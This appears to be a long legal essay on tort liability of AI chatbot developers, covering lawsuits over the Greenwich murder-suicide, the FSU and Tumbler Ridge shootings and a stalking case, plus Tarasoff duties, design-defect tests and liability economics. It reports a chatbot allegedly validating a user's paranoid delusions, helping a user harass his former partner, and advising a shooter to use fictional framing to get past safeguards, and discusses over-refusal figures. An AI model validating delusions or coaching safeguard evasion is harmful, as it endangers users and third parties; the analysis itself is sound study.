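Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself on 5 August 2025, at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes videos he posted of the conversations, in which ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill and that he had a divine purpose. It also agreed that his mother was monitoring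 him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him. According to the lawsuit, it told him he had "awakened" it into consciousness. The chatbot had joined in a delusion that his mother was an enemy, though this was not strictly roleplay, because nobody had proposed a story.

Adams's estate sued first, filing against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in state court in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. It accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. This was the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court 18 days later. Both estates claim strict liability and negligence over the design and the missing warnings, along with unfair competition and wrongful death. Each also brings the claims that the dead person could have brought if they had lived.

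OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss the federal suit or pause it in favour of the state one. He refused on 13 April 2026, and according to the Daily Journal he wrote that the company had "repeatedly misstate[d] the law" on when federal courts must defer to state courts. He reasoned that the two deaths raise different questions. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what OpenAI knew, and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself "may not be the same risk" as the risk to Adams. Both suits can go ahead, but the judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, whether it caused either death or whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

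OpenAI can ask a federal jury to reduce any award to Soelberg's estate because of his own conduct. It has no such argument against Adams, whose lawyers say she never used ChatGPT and did not know it was telling her son she was a threat. Her estate could still lose part of its non-economic damages if the state court follows *Weidenfeller* and the jury puts most of the fault on her son.

Her estate may also find it harder to show that OpenAI should have expected this harm. The company's published estimates cover users who may be suicidal or psychotic, which is weaker evidence that it should have expected violence towards others. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing anyone, and the estate said when it sued that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. If that history includes a flag about danger to his mother, the estate's claim becomes much stronger, because OpenAI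 would have had notice of a threat to a particular person. Otherwise, the estate must rely on the argument that ChatGPT helped create the danger.

### Florida State University

Tiru Chabba was one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Martin reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that state authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about timing, location and weapons. The accused man, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. Joshi's claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and battery, which normally requires the defendant to have intended the contact. Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor filed a second federal suit in August against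 OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

Joshi's case is mainly that ChatGPT supplied useful information and should have alerted someone. None of the published allegations describe a roleplay or a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) replies that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal murderous intent. That is a good defence of any one answer, but a weaker one if the questions looked alarming together. Peart and colleagues found that some models are much worse at noticing warning signs when users scatter them through a conversation.

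In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Published reports do not mention anyone at OpenAI reviewing the account before the attack. Joshi said in a statement that "OpenAI knew this would happen," because it had happened before, but general knowledge about users does not amount to notice about this one. Unless the evidence shows that OpenAI had such notice, hers looks like the weakest of these suits.

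### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local secondary school and herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence. The company did not tell the police, and she opened a second account.

OpenAI and Altman now face 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Thirty of them followed a failed mediation, which the province's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of abandoning (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the shooter's first account considered her a credible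 threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for contacting them. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

If the plaintiffs' account is right, OpenAI's own staff predicted serious violence by this particular user, so the company could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Joshi appears to lack comparable evidence. The ban helps OpenAI because it was a real precaution, but it also confirms that the company took the conversations seriously. A jury might question how much a ban achieves if the banned person can sign up again. OpenAI has a better argument on causation, since an unspecific report in June might not have led police to prevent an attack the following February.

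The reported conversations involve fiction as a pretext and show no sign of a shared delusion. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to use fictional framing to get past its safeguards. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI would struggle to blame her alone for the pretext, as it would in *Raine* if the chatbot brought up creative writing first.

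The logs should soon make some of this clear. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep them secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She said "a central issue" in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

OpenAI has asked her to dismiss the suits. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, where, according to the plaintiffs, some families could recover little more than funeral costs. In November it also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. Published reports do not show a ruling on either motion.

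### A woman who wrote to OpenAI

The clearest notice to OpenAI appears in a suit that involves no death, filed in San Francisco in April 2026 by a woman suing as Jane Doe. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* reproduces much of her complaint. Doe alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. She says it also helped him write clinical-looking reports portraying her as psychologically defective, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. As in Soelberg's case, the chatbot allegedly reinforced the user's delusion, but Doe's former boyfriend also used it to harass her.

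According to Doe, OpenAI's software flagged the man in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated his account. A member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored it. In November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker and asked for help. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but she says it did nothing. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

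If Doe can prove this, OpenAI knew who the dangerous user was, whom he was targeting and how he was using its product. That makes negligent entrustment a natural claim, because OpenAI could have cut off his access at any moment, unlike someone who has already lent out a car. But the rule is about lending physical things, so a court would still have to extend it to online accounts.

The law professor Eugene Volokh, who analysed Doe's complaint on The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that product and negligence claims usually require a physical injury, while Doe's harm is mainly emotional distress. He also argues that the First Amendment generally bars negligence claims over the content of speech, as courts have held in cases about films, songs and television programmes. Doe can answer that she is suing over the decision to restore an account. Volokh thinks she might do better with a claim for negligent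 defamation, which allows damages for distress without physical injury, although her complaint did not include one.

### *Tarasoff* and a duty to protect

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, has asked the court to treat OpenAI somewhat like a therapist. He relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the best-known case on a special relationship with a dangerous person. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her.

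The California Supreme Court held that once therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. Under a later California statute, therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 more that only permit therapists to disclose a threat.

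Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. OpenAI is right about the statute, but judges created the original duty by reasoning about the therapist's relationship with the patient, and they could extend it. They have been reluctant to, and in *Nally* the court that created the duty refused to make pastors responsible for preventing a suicide.

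A bigger obstacle for the Tumbler Ridge families may be *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Unless the chat logs name targets, OpenAI can argue that the people at the school were not identifiable either. Doe was identifiable, but she already knew about the danger and needed OpenAI to restrict the account, so a duty only to warn would have done little for her.

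Lior would extend a limited version of the *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies. It would cover conversations that automated systems flag as potentially dangerous, and a company could meet it by restricting the account or, in extreme cases, alerting the police or an emergency contact. She considers Tumbler Ridge a relatively straightforward case because software had flagged the content and people had reviewed it. The duty could also protect users from themselves, and she suggests that *Gavalas*, with its 38 alleged flags, might qualify. One advantage is that a court could apply the duty as ordinary negligence without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

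#### False alarms

Lior acknowledges that predicting violence is difficult even for trained psychiatrists. The number of chatbot users makes it harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 of 800 million users are planning serious violence. A very good detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users would flag 720 dangerous users and about 80,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Many of the false alarms would presumably come from people writing thrillers or playing villains.

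A duty to report every flag would therefore be a bad rule, but these figures are not evidence against a duty to report once a trained reviewer has read the conversation and believes the threat. The company would then make far fewer reports and have a reason for each one.

#### Privacy

An AI company holds the private conversations of millions of people, far more than a therapist sees. Lior worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to watch everybody and give governments access to what they find. She also argues that a narrow duty is easier to justify for AI companies than it was for therapists, because therapists owe their patients confidentiality and AI users have only weak legal privacy.

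That second argument is legally sound but not very reassuring, because people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist. Some might stop if they knew that a bleak joke could lead to a police visit. Restricting an account discloses nothing, so a court could reasonably expect a developer to do it on less suspicion than would justify calling the police.

#### The reward for not looking

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a strong claim partly because OpenAI had a review team that noticed the danger. Plaintiffs suing a company that never checked would have no flags or worried employees to cite. If liability depended only on actual knowledge, the easiest way for companies to limit it would be to stop checking.

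Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, given how much evidence of harm already exists. *Tarasoff* covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised as well as those the therapist did recognise. Applying that standard to AI companies would close the loophole, but it would also require some monitoring of every user, which raises the privacy objection. A sensible compromise would require automated checks for serious threats and have people read only the conversations those checks flag.

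### The draft SAFE AI Act

Congress could make some of these arguments about duty unnecessary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and would leave stronger state laws in place.

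Whether the clause covers harm that a user intended depends on whose intention counts. If "unintended" means unintended by the developer, nearly every case in this section might qualify, since nobody accuses OpenAI of wanting these attacks. If it means that neither the developer nor the user intended the action, a planned shooting would not. The narrower reading seems more natural, because the clause concerns what the model does to a third party. That describes an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while carrying out a harmless task better than it describes Florida and Tumbler Ridge, where the model produced text and a person did the shooting.

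Soelberg's case is harder to classify. He presumably intended to kill his mother but did not intend ChatGPT to persuade him that she was spying on him. Her estate could call those false accusations an unintended action against her, while OpenAI would say that what ChatGPT told her son was not an action against her. A clear definition in the final text could settle this.

Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, is aimed more directly at people like the watchman. It would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither proposal is law, so for now the people suing OpenAI over these attacks have to rely on state law and on cases about parking lots, therapists and borrowed cars.

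## Judging the design of a model with no single purpose

If Owen or the night watchman sues for defective design, jurors decide whether the chatbot itself should have worked differently. Juries routinely make this decision about ladders, which serve one purpose. Owen's chatbot also tutors schoolchildren, writes code and explains tax rules, so a change that would have kept him off the roof could make it worse at something else.

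### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. California reserves the test for cases that jurors can judge without an engineer's help, such as a parked car catching fire. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a collision drove a car's front wheel back into the floor and injured the driver's ankles. The California Supreme Court reasoned that ordinary drivers don't have a settled idea of how a car should hold up in such a crash, so jurors should weigh the design's risks and benefits instead.

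Jurors can know what they expect of a chatbot without understanding how it works, though chatbot companies will presumably argue that a language model is also too complicated for the test. Most jurors would expect a chatbot to admit that a story is a story when somebody sincerely asks. The ordinary user is harder to define, because a player wants the handler to insist that the mission is real, while somebody checking a tax rule wants the truth, and the same person can want both at different times.

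The test fits the watchman's case even less well, because he never used the chatbot and expected nothing of it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998). In that case, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against the maker of the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing, partly because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect.

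Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its benefits. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, has them consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Once the injured person proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states put the burden on the injured person, who must also present a reasonable alternative design.

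Jurors judging the design of a general-purpose model should count only the benefits that a safer version would lose. If the safer version would still write code and explain tax rules, those benefits don't favor either design. A company would be making the wrong comparison if it invited jurors to weigh all of the model's enormous benefits against one man's broken hip.

### Four alternative designs for the spy story

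#### Refusing all dark fiction

A ban on grim stories would have done little to protect Owen, because his adventure was not especially dark when he proposed it. It might have blocked the pretext Adam used in *Raine*, but he could have used another. The ban would also stop novelists from getting help with scenes of murder and war, deprive players of most thrillers, and prevent trainee therapists from practising on a simulated client in despair.

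Strict models have also tended to refuse harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on requests that only looked dangerous. Models that refused more of the truly harmful requests also refused more of these harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. But the trade-off is not fixed. In Anthropic's own tests, the Claude models it released in late 2025 refused well below 1% of harmless requests. Those models could still write dark fiction, so the figure does not show what users would lose under a ban.

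An injured user would have to prove that the ban would have covered the conversation and that a milder story would not have led to the same injury. Courts are also unwilling to condemn a whole category of product unless it is very dangerous and has little social value, and crime novels are hard to describe that way.

#### Leaving character when distress appears

The best alternative design Owen could propose is a model that steps out of the story when the user seems to be in trouble or sincerely asks whether it is real. Peart and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 responded to scattered signs of distress 3% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 87% of the time, which suggests that developers can build something like this. Martinez won his tyre case because competitors already used a safer design, and Owen could likewise point to a competitor's model that responds to distress more often. The comparison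 is imperfect because the test conversations contained no roleplay, and a model that responds to distress in other conversations might still stay in character during a roleplay.

A check that pauses a story to ask whether the user is all right will interrupt some people needlessly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people are in the middle of a story and 1,000 of them have lost track of what is real. A check that catches 800 of the 1,000 and wrongly interrupts 1% of everyone else would needlessly interrupt about 10,000 people, or roughly twelve for each person it correctly interrupted. That ratio is tolerable here because a novelist who is wrongly interrupted only has to read two sentences and reply that all is well before returning to the plot. It would be intolerable if every alarm sent the police to somebody's door. A clinic that trains therapists would need a way to turn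 the check off, since its exercises deliberately involve distress.

Owen's expert could replay his transcript many times, with and without the check, and count how often the model's replies were truthful. The company could run the same check on ordinary thrillers and count the interruptions. Published tests of needless refusal mostly use single requests, so they are a poor substitute for these two tests.

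#### Limiting sessions or memory

A shorter memory would have made a five-week plot harder to sustain. But novelists would also lose their casts of characters, players would lose their campaigns, and therapists' clients could not resume rehearsed conversations. If the limit applied to everything, people who use the chatbot for work would lose their notes too. Adam's Law will require both kinds of limit by default for children, which shows that the design is feasible but not that adults should have to accept it.

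This change would probably prevent a minority of failures. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time with the long history and 30.0% without it, so removing the history would have avoided about 27% of the failures. A claimant normally has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and 27% is well short of half. Owen might have a stronger claim than the average user, because his story depended on details from earlier weeks. But he could have pasted the plot into each new conversation, as one participant in the chat-log study did with a chatbot's personality.

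#### A separate mode for adult fiction

A developer could restrict its most convincing characters to a separate mode that checks users' ages and looks different on screen. Outside that mode, the model would drop a character as soon as a user seemed to take it seriously. Novelists and adult players would lose little except some privacy when they proved their age, and a clinic could register its therapists once.

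This design would mainly protect children. Character.AI has gone further, barring users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters since November 2025, so a company would find it hard to argue that such a division is impossible. A family would still need evidence that the age check would have stopped their child. Owen is 41 and would have passed the check. He would have to prove that the different look would have kept the boundary clear to him for five weeks, and the experiments on warning labels give little reason to expect that.

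### Uses the developer never chose

A court can compare a ladder accident with what the maker says the ladder is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to use for that comparison. The rule on foreseeable use helps only a little, because nearly every use of a general model is foreseeable. Even if jurors know that people will use the model as a spy, they still don't know how well it should perform that role.

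The developer's own rules may be a better standard. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, and jurors could compare Owen's transcript with such a document. Unfortunately, this favours a developer that publishes nothing, or only vague promises, because a jury has less to hold against it.

### Answers that vary from run to run

A model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a true answer one time and a false one the next. The malfunction rule fits this problem better than the rule on manufacturing defects, because every user talks to the same model. Under the malfunction rule, jurors may infer a defect from an accident that normally happens only when something is wrong with the product, such as the brakes failing on a new car. Ramakrishnan would add a similar rule to negligence for models that clearly fail to behave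 as safely as people may legitimately expect. Such a rule would fit Owen's case if jurors agree that no sound chatbot would give the answer he received, but it would not cover a reply that is merely unwise.

Because a model's answers vary randomly, causation can also only be estimated as a probability. If the rates of delusion-linked behaviour that Moore and colleagues measured held for a particular conversation, GPT-5.4 would have avoided about 69% of GPT-4o's bad replies, so it would more likely than not have avoided the one that caused the harm. If a safer design would have cut the rate of bad replies only from 40% to 25%, it would have prevented more than a third of them, but no claimant could show that theirs would probably have been prevented.

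Courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, and they sometimes relax the rules. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), about a patient who received an overdose. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

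Mukherjee and Chang would go further and replace such inquiries with strict liability or no-fault compensation, because they think nobody can reliably separate what the human contributed from what the machine did. That seems too pessimistic when there is a chat log, which records who wrote every sentence, although it cannot show how much each sentence changed what the other party wrote next.

### Models that change after release

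The risk-utility test depends on what was feasible when the company supplied the product. A ladder is supplied once, while a developer may update a chatbot several times during a single roleplay. Courts would have to identify which version wrote each important message, and the developer's records should make that possible.

American law may also require a maker that learns of a serious danger after a sale to warn past buyers if it can find them, but the maker usually need not recall the product unless a regulator orders it to. These duties are light because a manufacturer cannot easily change products it has already sold. The developer of a hosted model can change every user's copy at once, so that reason does not apply, and a court could sensibly treat each new conversation as a new supply of the product. The EU's new directive deals with this more directly by keeping a manufacturer liable,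 while the software is under its control, for defects caused by its updates or by a missing safety update.

In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs in strict liability cases use a redesign made after an injury to help prove a defect. Federal courts generally do not allow that, though a plaintiff may use the redesign to show that a safer version was feasible if the company disputes this. The families in San Francisco could therefore make more use of OpenAI's later models as evidence than Joel Gavalas could make of Google's in federal court.

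Updates can hurt people too. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. A jury weighing a redesign should count that kind of distress, but it is a weak reason to leave a dangerous model in place.

### Characters that somebody else wrote

Suppose a small games company had built the spy app on the developer's model and instructed the handler never to admit that the mission was fiction. The games company would be the obvious defendant, and the developer would look like a component supplier. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, sets out two rules that Judge Conway applied to Google in *Garcia*. A component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it was substantially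 involved in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

The second rule is fairly easy to apply, because it depends on what the two companies did together. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) reports that the complaint in *Garcia* alleged that Google had also provided infrastructure the app could not run without. The first rule is harder to apply, because a model that obeys its instructions is doing what a component should. But Anthropic's rule about sincere questions applies whatever the deployer wants, so a developer can evidently set a minimum standard, and a court could find a model without one defective.

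The comparison with a bolt also fails because the developer usually runs the model on its own computers and processes every message. The developer could therefore notice the games company's instruction, while a bolt maker has no similar way to notice a badly built bridge.

If Owen writes the character himself, the rule on components does not apply, because he is not a manufacturer. He also has not altered the product, since setting up a character is ordinary use. His contribution should instead be counted when fault is divided by percentage.

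### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run a copy. They then cannot see conversations with those copies, interrupt a story or withdraw the model. A safeguard in the app does not work as an alternative design, because the person who downloads the model may write a different app. Only safeguards trained into the weights are included in every download, and further training can remove those.

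The defence for later alteration helps a developer when somebody has removed the model's safeguards. Ramakrishnan doubts that victims should have a claim in that situation, because allowing one could make open release prohibitively expensive. The defence does not cover a model that its developer released without adequate safety testing. A duty to warn after release is possible but weak, since the developer can post a notice but may not know who has a copy.

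Product liability may not apply to a model released for free, because it covers commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably applies to a company that gives a model away to promote its business, but almost certainly doesn't apply to a release with no commercial motive. The EU directive similarly excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Extending product law to every release would expose even a hobbyist who puts the model in a free app to liability, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable. Ordinary negligence fits better, since a court can ask whether releasing the weights was reasonable given what the developer knew.

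Even then, proof may be difficult. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack often cannot show which open model the attacker used, whereas a hosted service can keep logs. Owen would have less trouble, because the transcript would probably be on his own computer.

### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

All of these product rules apply only if a chatbot is a product. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in court as a software-based service. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one". According to Rinkerman, Vandana Joshi argues in her complaint that OpenAI itself has called ChatGPT a product. That could persuade a jury, but it is a weak legal argument because businesses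 also use the word for services, as banks do when they call savings accounts products.

The law offers little guidance because it developed around physical objects. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, suggests that this mattered because a manufacturer's safety decisions are fixed in the object, so a court can judge the object without judging anyone's conduct. A developer's safety decisions seem to be fixed in a model's weights in the same way on any given day.

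Geistfeld sees more difficulty in the distinction some courts have drawn between an app's content, which they treat as a service, and the way the app delivers that content, which can be a product. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia*. All of a chatbot's output is information, so if all information counted as a service, no claim about what a chatbot wrote could be a product claim.

Courts are split on whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's app is one, and a federal judge in California has allowed product liability claims over particular features of social media. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes an "increased willingness" among courts to treat AI as a product. But in 2023 the Los Angeles court that later tried K.G.M.'s case ruled that social media platforms are not products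 under California law.

That court still let the negligence claims go ahead, and the jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube rested on negligence. So a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would not end the San Francisco cases. It would make them harder to win:

- The families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI would no longer have to justify its design under the risk-utility test.
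- A deployer that merely passed on somebody else's model would be liable only for its own carelessness.
- OpenAI's terms of use could limit more of what adults recover.
- California's rules of evidence would stop the families from using later fixes to prove negligence.

Providing a service can also create liability. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence while helping somebody conduct a lawsuit. A company that calls its chatbot a service may have to explain which profession's standards apply to it, and there is no obvious answer for a chatbot acting as a spy handler.

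Ramakrishnan makes the strongest case for relying mainly on negligence. A developer writes a model's standing instructions, and jurors can fairly call those a design. But the developer doesn't design the weights, which are found through an automated search during training. If a dangerous behavior survived because the developer tested too little, asking jurors to consider "an alternative design" will probably confuse them, because the fault lay in the testing. The same is true if human reviewers ignored a warning. And if jurors find that the design was sound, California courts may not let them call it negligent. This is a risk for plaintiffs who plead defective design under both strict liability and negligence, as in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

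Owen can avoid much of this difficulty because he only has to say that the app should have included a check that steps out of the story, not how the weights should have differed. Ramakrishnan is also open to strict liability for a few extreme kinds of behaviour, such as when a model actively validates a user's clearly psychotic delusions. Such a narrow rule might cover Jonathan Gavalas's conversations if the allegations are true. Owen's third-week question would be a borderline case.

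Whether a model is labelled a product may matter less in practice than the kind of complaint. Keenan and colleagues describe courts asking whether an alleged defect resembles the design choices that product law already covers, such as defaults and safeguards. They add that a company may have to hand over its internal safety tests even if it later wins on the law. Legislators could settle whether models are products. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for the states, would declare the most advanced models products and their developers manufacturers. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

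### Character apps and general assistants

An app that offers only characters is easier to judge than a general-purpose model. Its purpose is to make people feel that they are talking to somebody, so a court can ask whether it does this reasonably safely, as it would for a fairground ride. The company cannot cite coding or tax advice as benefits, or plausibly claim that it did not expect users to become intensely attached.

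The narrow purpose helps such a company in one respect, because everybody who opens the app expects fiction. An adult who asks a pirate character whether his ship is real has little reason to complain about the answer. A general assistant also gives its users facts that it presents as true. If Owen had used his chatbot to check a tax rule in the afternoon, he had more reason to believe it in the evening. The general assistant also has a normal voice to return to, so making it leave the story would change its design less. Courts should probably expect less realism from the character app's warnings and more truthfulness from the general assistant.

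### What the American Law Institute has proposed so far

The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement left courts to decide whether software is a product. The institute is now drafting principles for AI in a project its council approved in October 2024, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are the drafters, and the participants include lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as Judge Kuhl, who handled the social media trial. There are too few decisions to restate, so the drafters are reasoning from existing principles.

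Only members and participants can read the drafts, and outsiders know about them largely from Geistfeld's interview in May 2026. The first principle is that ordinary tort law applies to AI. The next is that anyone who distributes, provides or releases a model owes reasonable care. The drafters' first attempt to separate products from services got a lukewarm response, and they rewrote it before an American Law Institute meeting on 26 June.

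They also want each company's duties to match what it can control. Only the original developer can choose the data that trains the base model, while the company that offers the finished app may be responsible for monitoring. This division would suit the games company's spy app if the developer could not also see the conversations. Geistfeld largely agrees with Lior that it is enough for general kinds of risk to be foreseeable.

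He suggests that courts could judge AI agents that deal with people online by comparing their behaviour with that of a reasonable person, without looking inside the model. He had financial transactions in mind, but the comparison also works well for Owen's case. A person running a spy game would, one hopes, stop it if a sleepless player asked whether it was real.

The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* leaves much of what is disputed unaddressed. It covers only bodily injury and property damage, which excludes distress like Jane Doe's. The drafters have put off the question of when users are liable for harming other people, and in May they had not yet worked through causation. The council and then the members must approve each part. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take about a decade, though he thinks courts will start citing the drafts well before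 then.

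## What each rule does to spending on safety

Courts decide who pays only after somebody has been hurt, but developers and users can anticipate that decision. A developer that expects to pay when a spy story harms a user has a reason to build a check that makes the AI break character. If Owen expects to bear the loss himself, he has a reason to stop playing once he stops sleeping. Economists compare liability rules by how much harm each one prevents and what the precautions cost.

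### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. The employee who should have been on board had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving the barge unattended was careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. The court reduced the compensation that the barge's owner was seeking. Hand was therefore using the formula to judge an injured party's own care, although lawyers now use it mostly against defendants.

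William Landes and Richard Posner refined the formula in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987) by comparing the burden of a little more care with the harm it would prevent. A developer that already runs one safety check is careless for omitting a second only if the harm the second would prevent exceeds its burden. That burden, B, should include what users lose. If a check annoys a million novelists, their annoyance is part of B even though the developer does not bear it.

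### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot's roleplay feature would cause an average of $10 million of harm a year if nobody took care. The developer can spend $3 million a year on a check that makes the chatbot step out of a story. Users can take breaks and stop when a story starts to worry them, losing time and enjoyment worth $1 million a year.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
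|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Developer only | $3m | $4m | $7m |
| Users only | $1m | $8m | $9m |
| Both | $4m | $2m | $6m |

The total cost is lowest when both the developer and the users take care. Each side's precaution passes Hand's test whatever the other side does, because the developer's always prevents $6 million of harm and the users' always prevents $2 million.

If users bear every loss, the developer has no reason to spend its $3 million. Users would suffer $10 million of harm without taking care, or $8 million if they spent $1 million on care, so they take care and the total cost is $9 million. This assumes that users cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that if buyers could see how risky each company's product was, even a company with no liability would take care, because buyers would pay more for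 a safer product. But few people choosing a chatbot know that one model notices scattered signs of distress far more often than another.

If the developer pays for every injury and has no defence, it builds the check because $3 million plus $4 million is less than $10 million. Users get full compensation, so they have no financial reason to take care, and the total is $7 million.

Negligence with shared fault does best. This assumes that courts expect both precautions, that a party who alone was careless pays for all the harm, and that two careless parties divide it. If users are careful, the developer can spend $3 million on the check or pay for $8 million of harm, so it builds the check. Users then bear the remaining harm, because the developer was not careless, and they spend $1 million to reduce it from $4 million to $2 million. The precautions and remaining harm total $6 million. Nobody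 is careless, so, as Shavell points out, nobody actually pays a percentage, but the prospect of paying one is enough to make both sides take care.

Strict liability can also reach $6 million if a court reduces the award for the user's own fault, as California courts do. With the check in place, careless users would cause $4 million of harm and bear only their share of it. They would spend $1 million to avoid that harm only if they expected their share to be above 25%.

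### When users underestimate the risk

Most people who enjoy a story probably do not expect to lose track of it. Suppose users believe the risk is a quarter of its true size. Their $1 million of care then seems to prevent only $500,000 of harm, so they stop taking it. (In this example, they would stop once they believed the risk was half its true size or less.)

| Rule | Total if users judge the risk correctly | Total if users see a quarter of it |
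|---|---|---|
| Users bear everything | $9m | $10m |
| Developer pays for everything | $7m | $7m |
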